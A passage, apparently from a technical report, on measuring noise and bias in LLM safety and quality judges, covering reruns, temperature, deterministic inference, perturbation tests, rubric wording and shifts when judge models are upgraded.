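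Yorke also found that switching the judge from GPT-4.1 to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3 percent of outcomes, while rerunning GPT-4.1 three months later changed 20.0 percent. If Gemini was about as inconsistent as GPT-4.1, roughly half of the disagreement between the two judges was occasion noise, which choosing a better-matched judge would not remove. Yorke did not rerun Gemini, so this estimate is a guess.

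### What the noise does to a ranking

Most flips cancel out when scores are averaged. Between Yorke's first two runs, 105 prompts changed outcome, 56 in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other, and the average score moved by about one point out of 100. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of factual lists, found the same at a temperature of 0.7. Across five runs, 86 to 90 percent of its cases got identical scores, but no model's average varied by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1.

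In Ayyagari's study, the top model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten of Gemini's runs on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. No model went from beating the reference to losing to it. Lower in the AlpacaEval 2 ranking, two Llama models with win rates of 39.6 and 39.3 percent swapped places in four of the ten runs.

A low flip rate doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. Haiku changed almost none of its verdicts, yet its top five on Arena-Hard differed in at least 36 percent of pairs of runs, because two models were nearly tied for fifth place.

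The limited number of prompts is a larger problem for the rankings. If a model wins half of its 500 comparisons, its win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. At Gemini's average flip rate, occasion noise contributes at most √(0.025/500), or 0.7 points, which is no more than a tenth of the win rate's variance.

Occasion noise matters more when comparing two models, because the effects of prompts that are hard for both partly cancel, while the judge's flips between runs don't. To test how much this matters, Ayyagari repeatedly resampled the prompts, picked one run at random for each, and recalculated the ranking. Two neighbouring models counted as indistinguishable if the higher-ranked one stayed ahead in less than 95 percent of the samples.

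| Source of variation, Gemini as judge | Indistinguishable neighbours, Arena-Hard | Indistinguishable neighbours, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs only | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Prompts only | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Both | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Removing all occasion noise from this judge's scores wouldn't separate any more pairs. The same was true for the other judges, except for one additional pair under Sonnet 4.5. If the goal is a ranking, money for more judge calls is therefore better spent on new prompts than on reruns.

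### Fifteen expected winners

Ayyagari also listed fifteen pairs of models and the expected winner of each, such as a company's flagship over its budget model. The expectations came from vendors' product lines, model generations, public leaderboards and, for two pairs, Ayyagari's guess. Twelve expectations held in every run of Gemini, but only eight held in every run of every judge.

Changing the judge is more disruptive than rerunning the same one, but the drop from twelve to eight isn't quite a fair measure of the difference. Adding judges also adds runs, and one contrary run is enough for a pair to fail. Ayyagari's results for each judge allow a looser standard, in which the expected winner only has to lead in most of a judge's runs.

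| Standard | Gemini alone | Every judge |
|---|---|---|
| Expected winner leads in all ten runs | 12 | 8 |
| Expected winner leads in most runs | 13 | 10 |

Two of the three pairs that failed under Gemini alone did so in all ten runs, so its scores consistently contradicted the expectation. Only the third pair, the two Llama models, failed because of occasion noise. By the looser standard, changing the judge changes the result for three pairs.

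In one of those three, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above a Qwen model on Arena-Hard, while all three Claude judges ranked the Qwen model higher. This could be favouritism or a side effect of a length limit that cut off roughly 13 percent of the Arena-Hard answers. The judges may have differed in how they treated those answers.

### Above temperature zero

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports much more noise. Two small OpenAI models judged pairs of answers to 29 questions 50 times each, at the default temperature of 1.0, and also scored each answer separately 50 times. The flip rate averaged 13.6 percent, and 44.7 percent of the variance in the separate scores was within questions, meaning it came from the judge scoring the same answer repeatedly.

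The two flip rates aren't directly comparable. Yagubyan's is the share of runs that go against the majority, so a 7–3 split counts as 30 percent, compared with 47 percent under Ayyagari's definition. Yagubyan's 13.6 percent would be between 14 and 25 percent under that definition. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so a judge that favors whichever answer comes first would appear inconsistent when its input had actually changed.

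The 44.7 percent depends on the answers as much as on the judges. Almost all the answers were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so they differed little in quality. The noise had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. If the answers had differed in quality by a standard deviation of 2 points, the same noise would have made up 0.36/(4 + 0.36), or 8 percent, of the variance.

At temperature zero, Yagubyan's flip rates fell to 2.8 percent for one judge and 7.9 percent for the other. One question still had a flip rate of 50 percent. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's servers. But if the order of the answers was still random, a judge that always chose the first answer would also have a flip rate of 50 percent.

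*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) separates occasion noise from lasting patterns more completely. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays three times each at a temperature of 0.7. Differences in the judges' severity made up 16.7 percent of the variance, their lasting reactions to particular essays and essay topics 15.3 percent, and differences between repeated scores 7.8 percent. Occasion noise therefore made up about a fifth of system noise², and stable pattern noise about two fifths.

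In a smaller test at temperature zero, Sunkavalli found that the temperature setting had caused 38 to 100 percent of the occasion variance, depending on the judge, but severity shifted by no more than 9 points out of 1,000. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a similar result for 30 responses written to show different levels of flattery. The typical standard deviation over five runs rose from 0.07 at temperature zero to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the judge's average scores ranked the responses equally well at both.

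An evaluator may also run a judge at a high temperature without knowing it. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, the open-source safety-evaluation software of Japan's AI Safety Institute. Its code calls the judge without setting a temperature, so the provider applies its default of 1.0. At that setting, some borderline cases switched between pass and fail, with disagreement of up to about 50 percent over 20 runs.

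Greedy decoding made verdicts more consistent, but in a test of 690 calls across two providers, the verdicts on one or two of seven borderline cases still changed. Seven borderline cases can't show how often verdicts change across a whole safety test, but borderline cases are the most likely to decide whether a model passes.

Evaluators can't set some newer models to temperature zero. Tamba notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 no longer support the setting, and *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, found that GPT-6 Astra accepts only a temperature of 1. Evaluators who use these models as judges have to measure the occasion noise and reduce it by averaging repeated runs.

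The usual way to get a single verdict is to take the majority of several runs. If a judge calls a response unsafe 70 percent of the time, the majority verdict is unsafe 78 percent of the time with three runs and 92 percent with eleven. If the judge calls it unsafe only 55 percent of the time, the majority of eleven runs is unsafe just 63 percent of the time. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs in 86.6 percent of cases, and reaching 95 percent took eleven runs. For close calls, it may be more useful to report how the runs split.

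### Are reruns independent draws?

The calculation for majority votes and the occasion term in the formula for an average score both assume that runs are independent. Cached answers violate this assumption most severely, because ten copies of one verdict contain no more information than one.

Runs close together may also share server conditions. The exact mix of requests in a batch changes from second to second, so if that mix causes the variation, runs a minute apart are probably close to independent. But if busy hours bring larger batches, or the provider moves a model to new hardware, the conditions could last for hours or weeks. Scores from ten runs in one afternoon would then be closer to each other than to scores from a run next month, and the evaluator would underestimate the occasion noise.

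The published reruns are mostly close together in time. Ayyagari's took about 18 hours per judge, and Yorke made all the main runs in one day. Yorke also repeated a May run in August, and 20.0 percent of outcomes changed, slightly below the 21.2 percent for runs on the same day in October. Yorke didn't specify a dated model version for the May and August runs, so a model update could have added to the difference.

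This is evidence against a large effect of time for GPT-4.1, but it comes from a single pair of runs. The 95 percent interval around the same-day figure is 18.4 to 24.1 percent, so a difference of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

Conditions could also shift all the verdicts in a run in the same direction, as a bad mood on the day of the interview could for the federal judge. Such a shift would not average out across cases. If Yorke's 105 changed outcomes were independent, the numbers of changes in each direction would typically differ by about ten, and they actually differed by seven. But the average score rose by 1.2 points between those two runs, with an interval that barely excludes zero. The other two pairs of runs showed no clear shift.

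### Spreading the runs over days

An evaluator can test for effects of time by running the judge twice a day on several days. Suppose two runs on the same day disagree on 8 percent of yes/no verdicts, and two runs on different days disagree on 12 percent. Half of each rate gives a variance of 0.04 within a day and 0.06 overall, so 0.02 comes from differences between days. For d days with r runs on each, the occasion variance of a case's average verdict is

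between-day/d + within-day/(dr)

| Ten runs per case | Variance |
|---|---|
| All on one day | 0.024 |
| Two on each of five days | 0.008 |
| One on each of ten days | 0.006 |

An evaluator who made all ten runs on one day would see only the variation within that day and report 0.04/10 = 0.004, a sixth of the true figure. One run on each of ten days is the most precise design, but the evaluator couldn't tell how much of the variance comes from the day, because no two runs were made on the same day.

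With 300 cases, two runs on each of five days take 3,000 calls. The evaluator should spread the days over several weeks and schedule runs at both busy and quiet hours. The cases should include plenty of borderline responses, because scores on clear ones rarely flip, but the evaluator should report the borderline group separately so that it doesn't inflate the overall flip rate.

The evaluator also needs to turn off caching and record the model version that answers each call. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) recorded the version in a stability test of a grading model called Jev, and confirmed that the same one had answered all 2,250 requests. It also interleaved its five passes over the cases, which keeps a temporary change in the servers from affecting only one pass. In the five-day design, the evaluator can interleave each day's two runs in the same way.

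Sunkavalli used a smaller version of the same idea, in which every judge scored the same twelve essays at the start of data collection, when the date changed, and at the end. Twelve essays can show that a judge has become unavailable or changed a lot, but they are too few to measure a flip rate of a few percent.

Five days are enough to estimate how much individual verdicts vary from day to day, because the estimate uses all 300 cases. A shift that affects every case at once is harder to measure, because each day provides only one example of it. Estimating the variance of that shift from five days is as imprecise as estimating the variance between judges from five judges.

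## Judges that return the same score every time

Many people expect a computer to have no occasion noise. Sunstein (2022) writes in *Governing by Algorithm?* that "algorithms eliminate noise". MIT Sloan quotes Kahneman making the same point: "You present them the same problem twice, and you get the same output."

*Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023), a lecture by Sunstein published on the Blog of the APA, gives the example of a statistical formula that predicts whether a defendant on bail will flee or commit a crime. The formula gives the same risk whenever the inputs are the same, so it has no occasion noise. A court system that adopts it also replaces hundreds of disagreeing judges with one rule. *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society* (Mills, 2023) largely accepts Sunstein's theory but argues that technical details matter in practice.

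The hosted judges in the previous section gave varying verdicts even at temperature zero. A judge that always gives the same case the same score can still disagree with every other judge the evaluator might have chosen.

### How to get exact repetition

The simplest way to get the same score every time is to store each score and return it whenever the same input comes up. The judge itself would still vary if it were run again. If fresh runs would flag a response 60 percent of the time, the store keeps whichever verdict came first, including its occasion noise. Running a judge at a temperature above zero with one fixed random seed has the same effect.

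Greedy decoding removes random sampling. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a graphics processor (GPU) can repeat a calculation a thousand times with identical results if the batch doesn't change. So an evaluator who runs a judge locally, with the same cases in the same batches, should get the same scores each time. Shuffling the cases may change the batches and therefore the scores.

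Sending the cases one at a time doesn't fully solve this. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that a model's output can change when the software reuses its stored work on the beginning of a prompt. This is a particular risk for judges because their prompts usually begin with the same long rubric. The software may process the rubric from scratch on the first call and reuse that work on later ones.

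A more thorough solution is batch-invariant code, which adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that does this for SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. In one set of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode only one. Batch-invariant code slows a server down, so *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of each batch, which gave 15 to 324 percent more throughput.

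Results can still vary in a mode that is called deterministic, though. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested SGLang's mode and a similar one in vLLM, another open-source program. vLLM's documentation, *Batch Invariance*, still labels its mode a beta version. They checked whether the z values for the next token stayed identical, down to the bit, when they varied the batches, the reuse of stored work and how the software divided the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the values matched every time in three of the four setups. For Gemma 3 4B, all four setups had mismatches, and one vLLM setup matched in only 193 of 296 comparisons between batches. Qin and colleagues' own program matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

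Such a mismatch can change a verdict only when two tokens are almost equally likely, so a judge may still return identical verdicts. The evaluator can check this by running a few hundred cases twice, changing their order for the second run. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or type of GPUs can also change a model's answers, so the result holds only for the setup tested.

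### The decomposition without occasion noise

If the scores really do repeat, the score model loses its last term:

score = overall mean + case effect + judge effect + judge-by-case effect

When judges return the same score every time, one pass is enough to measure stable pattern noise because there is no occasion noise to subtract. In the worked example with three judges and four cases, the squared leftovers add up to 4 and there are six independent differences, so the estimated judge-by-case component is 4/6, or 0.67.

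This is much easier than with people. If the federal judges had been deterministic, all of their leftover 12.2 would have been stable pattern noise, and nobody would have needed the balanced set of cases to show that some of it was stable.

The shortcut doesn't work for stored scores from a judge that samples its verdicts, because storing a score fixes its occasion noise, which then can't be distinguished from a lasting reaction to the case. A lack of occasion noise also doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since a judge that labels every response safe has none either.

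### Ten copies of one run

Running a deterministic judge more times on the same cases does not make its average score more precise. An evaluator might mistakenly count the identical runs as new data.

Suppose the judge flags 20 of 100 responses as unsafe. The standard error of the flag rate is √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4.0 percentage points. Ten identical runs produce 1,000 verdicts, and using 1,000 in the formula reduces the standard error to 1.3 points. The 95 percent interval runs from about 17.5 to 22.5 percent instead of from 12 to 28. An interval that narrow would contain the judge's true flag rate for responses of this kind only about 46 percent of the time.

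Counting identical repeat verdicts as independent can also make a chance difference between models look significant. If the judge flags 20 of 100 responses from one model and 24 of 100 from another, on separate sets of prompts, the gap is 0.7 standard errors. If each verdict is counted ten times, the gap appears to be 2.2 standard errors, enough to pass the usual significance test.

The evaluator can avoid this by first averaging the runs for each case, then calculating the standard error from the 100 averages. The standard error then stays at 4.0 points if the runs are identical and falls by the right amount if they vary.

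### The probabilities behind a greedy verdict

A greedy judge writes "unsafe" every time, whether it gives that verdict a probability of 51 percent or 99 percent. If the software reports the probability p, the evaluator can calculate from a single call how much the verdict would vary over many reruns at temperature 1. For the judge in the earlier example, p is 0.73, so the variance would be 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20, and two runs would disagree 39 percent of the time.

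Strictly speaking, this is the occasion noise of a judge that samples its verdicts, and the greedy judge has none. But the probabilities show which verdicts are close calls and can also improve the scores. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, replaced the most likely score with the probability-weighted average of all possible scores. The average agreed better with known preferences in 92 of 120 comparisons.

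Much of the gain came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored each response separately from 1 to 9, without reasoning first, both responses had the same most likely score in 17 percent of pairs. On those pairs, the weighted average picked the preferred response 72 percent of the time. The gain was smaller on the safety questions, where accuracy rose from 88.5 to 89.7 percent. But accuracy on those questions fell from 76.2 to 73.0 percent for Llama 3.1 8B with reasoning.

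Reasoning before scoring also makes the probabilities less informative, because once a judge has argued that a response is dangerous, its verdict is nearly settled. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores had an average standard deviation of 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The probability of a verdict after a single argument can hide most of the uncertainty. Suppose half of the arguments a judge might write lead to "unsafe" with probability 0.98, and the other half with probability 0.02. Fresh runs would return "unsafe" about half the time, with a variance of 0.25. The probability after any single argument implies a variance of only 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.02.

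If the judge gives its verdict straight away, the evaluator can use the probabilities of the possible verdicts instead of running the judge repeatedly. If the judge reasons first, the evaluator has to sample its reasoning several times. SGLang's deterministic mode returns the same output for the same input and seed, even at temperatures above zero, so ten different seeds give ten separate samples that anyone with the same setup can reproduce.

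### Changing something that shouldn't matter

Another approach is to change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) does this with judges that look for social stereotypes. In a typical item, one of two employees on a double shift is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. The judge reads a model's response and decides whether it names one employee, the other or neither.

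Ryu and colleagues took 3,822 responses, built from 42 questions and 91 pairs of names, and damaged the text in five ways. The flip rate here is the share of responses whose verdict changed between the clean and the damaged version. These are the rates at the level of damage they consider realistic:

| Damage | Gemma 4 12B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost punctuation | 0.7% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 4.3% |
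| Informal spelling | 1.2% | 1.9% | 4.3% | 10.6% |
| Dialect particles | 1.4% | 2.1% | 4.5% | 12.0% |
| Typos | 1.2% | 1.7% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| Combined | 1.8% | 2.1% | 6.3% | 12.3% |

All the judges except GPT-5.4 ran locally with greedy decoding, so their flips should come from the damage. GPT-5.4 flipped close to 2 percent of its verdicts for every kind of damage, and ordinary variation between runs could produce a similar rate. Comparing one clean verdict with one damaged verdict can't rule that out.

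The weaker judges flipped mostly in one direction. With typos, Llama switched from "neither" to naming someone 240 times and the other way only twice. If the 242 flips had been equally likely to go either way, the two counts would typically have differed by about 16, and the share of responses naming someone would have moved by about 0.4 percentage points. The share actually moved by 6.2 points, and a larger test wouldn't have reduced that shift.

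Ryu and colleagues designed the damage to preserve the meaning but didn't have people check that it did. Typos can fall on the names, which may make it harder to tell whom a response refers to. The combined condition altered 47 percent of the words and punctuation, so it's debatable whether that much damage should make no difference to the score.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested eleven safety judges on topics such as self-harm and misinformation in *Safer or Luckier?*. In one test, the judge compared a response with a copy that began with an apology for being unable to answer but then gave the same content, so the correct verdict was a tie. In another, the judge compared responses from two models, and the researchers measured how much a model's win rate changed when they added an apology to its responses or switched the order of the two responses.

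The table shows six of the judges. A positive number means the judge favoured the apology or the first position. The rerun column gives the share of verdicts that changed when the judge received the same input again at temperature zero.

| Judge | Changed on rerun | Apology, otherwise identical pair | Apology, shift in win rate | Position, shift in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | +97 | +15 | −4 |
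| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9% | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Mistral 8x7B | 0.0% | +40 | +5 | −1 |
| Command R Plus | 0.7% | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | 1.6% | −49 | −8 | 0 |

Mistral 8x7B gave the same verdict on every rerun, yet it clearly preferred the apologetic copy. Consistent verdicts across reruns are therefore not evidence that a judge ignores superficial features.

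Across all eleven judges, the preference for the apologetic copy averages about +46 points. In the decomposition, this average is bias, and a larger panel of similar judges wouldn't remove it. The judges also vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 41 points, which is stable pattern noise. For position, the average shift in win rate is only −6 points and the standard deviation is about 15, so a mixed panel would cancel much more of the position effect.

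Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tried this with a panel of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing preferences. The panel was much less sensitive than the individual judges, but apologies and position still affected it.

The wording of the judge's own instructions can matter too. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, gave seven models the original instructions and three altered versions, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here it separates the quality of a response, θ, from the way a judge uses the scale under a particular wording. The chance of a score of at least k is

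1/(1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

where βₖ is the quality at which that chance reaches one half, and α is how sharply the chance rises around that point. Each wording has its own α and β, while θ stays the same.

Choi and colleagues then measured how much quality varied among responses with the same score. To accept a judge, they required that this figure vary by less than about 10 percent between wordings and that at least 70 percent of the variance in estimated quality reflect real differences. No model met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on six of the fourteen text criteria, which covered summaries, chat and general helpfulness rather than safety.

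More detailed instructions and reasoning often reduced the variation between wordings, but not always. For the naturalness of dialogue, they reduced GPT-4o's variation from 28 to 1 percent but raised GPT-4o mini's from 11 to 47 percent. These percentages are rough because each comes from only four wordings. They also might not reflect the effect of a wording that makes a judge uniformly harsher, because responses with the same score could remain just as similar in quality.

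### Small changes are not repeats

Adding typos to a response creates a new case, and rewording the instructions creates a new judge, so neither repeats the original judgment. The resulting flip rates measure sensitivity to the changes, so half the flip rate from typos does not estimate occasion variance.

This kind of flip rate depends on which changes the researcher picks. Llama's ranged from 4.3 to 12.3 percent depending on the change, and no mix of typos and missing punctuation is obviously correct. Reruns have a more natural population, which is the days and server conditions under which the judge will be used.

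Researchers also have to decide which features of a response shouldn't affect its safety score. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant count a fake citation as irrelevant to safety, and most judges marked responses down for it. Those judges may have been right, because a false claim about chemtrails arguably becomes more harmful when it cites "academic research".

The most important difference is that typos shift Llama's scores in the same direction every time, while the effects of a human judge's good and bad moods cancel out over enough days. A consistent reaction like Llama's is bias if most judges share it and stable pattern noise if they don't.

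The closest these studies come to a real repeat is varying which words are damaged. Ryu and colleagues chose the words at random, and Llama's flip rate stayed between 10.9 and 12.4 percent across four random versions of the combined damage. Comparing the verdicts on each response across many such versions would give a variance with a clear meaning, but only for that type and amount of damage.

### Crossing case features with wordings

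To separate consistent reactions from erratic ones, an evaluator can build test cases from chosen features, as in the sentencing study, and have the judge score them under several wordings. One version would work like this:

1. Choose 20 harmful topics.
2. For each topic, write eight responses that cover every combination of vague or specific instructions, an apology or none, and short or long text.
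3. Write a pool of rubric wordings that a careful evaluator would accept, and draw four at random.
4. Have each judge score all 160 responses once under each wording, which takes 640 calls per judge.

Specific instructions should raise the harm score, so varying them tests whether the judge responds to what matters. The apology and the length shouldn't change the score. Because all eight combinations appear, the effects of the features can be separated from one another, unlike some of the effects in the sixteen sentencing cases.

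The effect of an apology is the average score of the 80 responses with one minus the average of the 80 without. Suppose two judges show these effects on a harm scale from 0 to 10:

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Judge B | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.5 | 0.0 |

Judge A is about a point more lenient towards apologetic responses under every wording, so averaging over more wordings won't remove this leniency. Judge B's reaction depends on the wording, and averaging would largely cancel it. An evaluator who used only the first wording would conclude that both judges have lasting tendencies, in opposite directions.

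*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a regression framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing such data. The regression predicts each score from the judge, the model that wrote the response, the test question, and combinations of these. An evaluator could add terms for the wording and for each feature.

The regression places severity on a hidden continuous scale, and cutpoints divide that scale into scores. This suits scores that have a maximum and a minimum. A harsh judge can't score a response above 10, and a model that simply adds points for harshness would count the points lost to that limit as pattern noise.

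Dubois and colleagues illustrate the method with simulated data. In one example, a standard index of agreement between graders was below zero. Removing each grader's average severity raised it substantially, so most of the disagreement was level noise. The regression treats each score as partly random, but for a deterministic judge this randomness represents features the regression leaves out, not variation between reruns.

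The same design shows how many wordings a full evaluation needs. For one deterministic judge, n cases and w wordings, with every case scored under every wording, the variance of the average score is

case/n + wording/w + case-by-wording/(nw)

Adding cases does not shrink the wording term, just as it did not shrink the judge term in the earlier formula. Suppose the judge flags 20 percent of responses, with variance components of 0.149 for cases, 0.001 for wordings and 0.010 for their interaction. Changing the wording then typically moves the flag rate by about three percentage points.

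| Cases | Wordings | Calls | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 5, each on every case | 500 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 5, each on a fifth of the cases | 1,000 | 1.9 |

The earlier standard error of 4.0 points for 100 cases applied to one fixed wording. Allowing for other acceptable wordings raises it to 5.1. Dividing 1,000 cases at random among five wordings, instead of using one for all of them, cuts the standard error from 3.4 to 1.9 points without extra calls.

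## Judges that are upgraded or retrained

The judge effect in the score model has a clear meaning only if the judge stays the same while the scores accumulate. A deterministic judge meets that condition until someone replaces it. An LLM judge can change completely between one call and the next, whereas human judges usually change gradually. A federal judge may become milder over twenty years, but this year's sentences will probably look much like last year's. Only something like the Sentencing Guidelines moves many judges at once.

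A provider may withdraw a model or put a new one behind the same name. Ayyagari had planned to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with an older Gemini version, but the cloud platform withdrew the older one during the study. An evaluator may also switch to a newer judge because it seems better, or a team may retrain its own safety classifier on new data. They can then run the old and new judges side by side, but when a provider makes the change, the old judge may be gone before anyone notices.

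An upgraded or retrained judge has a lot in common with the old one, such as its developer and much of its training data, so it isn't an independent draw from the population of judges. But its severity and its reactions to particular cases may have changed, so it isn't a repeat of the old judge either.

### Six upgrades in two model families

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, followed two series of upgrades. One was four sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The other was four successive releases from the company MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. All eight judges worked through the same four datasets at a temperature of 0.1. These are the accuracies of the smallest and largest Qwen3 judges:

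| Dataset | Cases | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (adversarial pairs of responses) | 419 | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| PandaLM (pairs on broad topics) | 894 | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (pairs with human preferences) | 1,997 | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| Judge's Verdict (single answers, three-level labels) | 200 | 59.5% | 53.0% |

Most of the gain on LLMBar came from the first step, since the 4B judge already reached 61.7 percent. Yang and colleagues tested each step with McNemar's test, which checks whether the cases that only one of the two judges got right split evenly between them. After correction for 18 tests, only the step from 1.7B to 4B was significant, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. Between adjacent MiniMax releases, accuracy never differed by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of the nine tests was significant even without the correction.

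An upgrade can change many of a judge's verdicts without changing its accuracy. Two releases that each pick the preferred response in 85 percent of pairs could disagree on as many as 30 percent of them, so an evaluator who wants to compare this year's scores with last year's has to count the changed verdicts.

The more accurate judges were less biased, but still clearly biased. Swapping the order of the two responses changed 32.0 percent of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 11.7 to 14.7 percent for the MiniMax judges. The newest MiniMax release, M2.7, was at the top of that range. Yang and colleagues also padded responses with harmless filler and measured a verbosity bias of 0.547 for the smallest Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 for MiniMax.

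They then tried juries, in which one judge votes several times at a temperature of 0.7 and the majority wins. For the smallest Qwen3 judge on LLMBar, accuracy was 46.3 percent with one vote, 47.5 with three and 48.2 with five. Errors across repeated votes had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for the MiniMax judges. By the earlier formula for correlated judges, five votes are equivalent to about 1.03 independent votes for Qwen3 and 1.3 to 1.4 for MiniMax. Repeated votes average out only occasion noise, and most of these errors persisted from vote to vote. Such a jury also gives no protection against an upgrade, because all its votes come from the same judge.

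### Are newer judges harsher?

Ayyagari had two versions of Claude Sonnet score the same MT-Bench answers, and the average fell from 8.33 under Sonnet 4.5 to 7.64 under Sonnet 4.6. On Arena-Hard, the two versions ranked about 5 of the 45 pairs of tested models in opposite orders (a Kendall's τ of 0.78). Rerunning either version reversed only about two pairs on average.

The upgrade also changed the judge's consistency. Sonnet 4.6 flipped fewer verdicts than Sonnet 4.5 on Arena-Hard but was less consistent on the first turn of MT-Bench, where the leading model in a pair changed from one run to the next in 14.7 percent of comparisons, up from 12.2 percent. An evaluator therefore has to measure occasion noise again after an upgrade.

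Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested whether newer judges are always harsher, which would let evaluators predict the direction of the shift. They had three pairs of adjacent open-weight versions score the same proposals for machine-learning research. The table gives the average shift, in standard deviations of the scores, and the share of the top 30 percent of proposals that changed. The last column shows how much of that change exceeded what rerunning the same version produced.

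| Upgrade | Average shift (+ is stricter) | Top 30% replaced | Beyond rerunning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | −0.33 | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | +0.11 | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | −0.45 | 59% | 14 points |

Qwen became more lenient, and Gemma's shift could be zero. In a later check, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4. The direction of the shift seems unpredictable.

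Mistral's average is misleading because the new version gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal and none of its outputs failed to parse, so a pipeline that checks only for errors would have missed the problem. The failure depended on the task, since the same version still distinguished good from bad in code reviews.

Newer judges aren't reliably better from one release to the next. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested successive Gemini Flash models as judges of search results. With one prompt, exact agreement with the reference labels peaked at version 3.6 and fell in 3.7 and 3.8. Over longer spans, the improvement can be clear. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, rose from 0.309 for GPT-4o to 0.487 for GPT-4.1 and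 0.606 for GPT-5.4.

### Adding versions to the score model

To allow for upgrades, the score model needs separate terms for a judge's family and its version:

score = overall mean + case effect + family effect + version effect + case-by-family effect + case-by-version effect + occasion effect

The family effect is the average severity of all versions in a model family, such as Claude Sonnet. The version effect is how far one version's severity is from that average. Statisticians call the version effect nested because each version belongs to only one family. Sonnet 4.6 has no counterpart among the Gemini models, so there is no general "4.6 effect" to estimate.

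If one version scores n cases r times each, the variance of its average score is

case/n + family + version + (case-by-family + case-by-version)/n + occasion/(nr)

where each word again stands for a variance component. More cases and more reruns leave the version term as it was.

Reruns can't reveal its size either. Two runs of one version on the same cases share every effect except the occasion effects, so the difference between their averages has a variance of 2 × occasion/n. The version effect cancels whether it is zero or two points. A judge that never flips a verdict could still shift by any amount at its next release. For two different versions in the same family, the variance of the difference is

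2 × version + 2 × case-by-version/n + 2 × occasion/(nr)

so estimating the version component takes at least two versions.

Two versions are barely enough to estimate the variance between versions. The two Sonnet versions' averages on MT-Bench differ by 0.69 points. Ignoring the small contributions of the other two terms, this gives an estimated version variance of 0.69²/2, or 0.24, and a standard deviation of 0.49 points. With only one independent difference, the 95 percent interval for the standard deviation runs from about 0.2 to 16 points, on a scale from 1 to 10. The interval also assumes that versions are random draws, although each one usually builds on the last. Treating the two versions as fixed and measuring the shift between them is more useful.

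Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change, which call for different responses. If only the judge's severity has changed, the evaluator can adjust the scores. If the judge now ranks the cases differently, adjusting the old scores won't recover the new order, so the evaluator has to rescore the cases or keep the old judge. If the scores have collapsed onto one value, as Mistral's did, the evaluator shouldn't use the new judge for that task. The score model has no term for such a collapse because it assumes that case effects shift every judge's scores by the same amount.

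### Telling a changed judge from a changed model

Suppose the old judge flagged 12 percent of model A's responses in January, and the new judge flags 17 percent of model B's in June. Model B may be less safe, the new judge may be stricter, or both. If the evaluator has kept model A's old responses, rescoring them with the new judge will help separate these explanations, whereas collecting more responses from model B won't.

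| | Model A's responses | Model B's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 12% | not scored |
| New judge | 17% | 17% |

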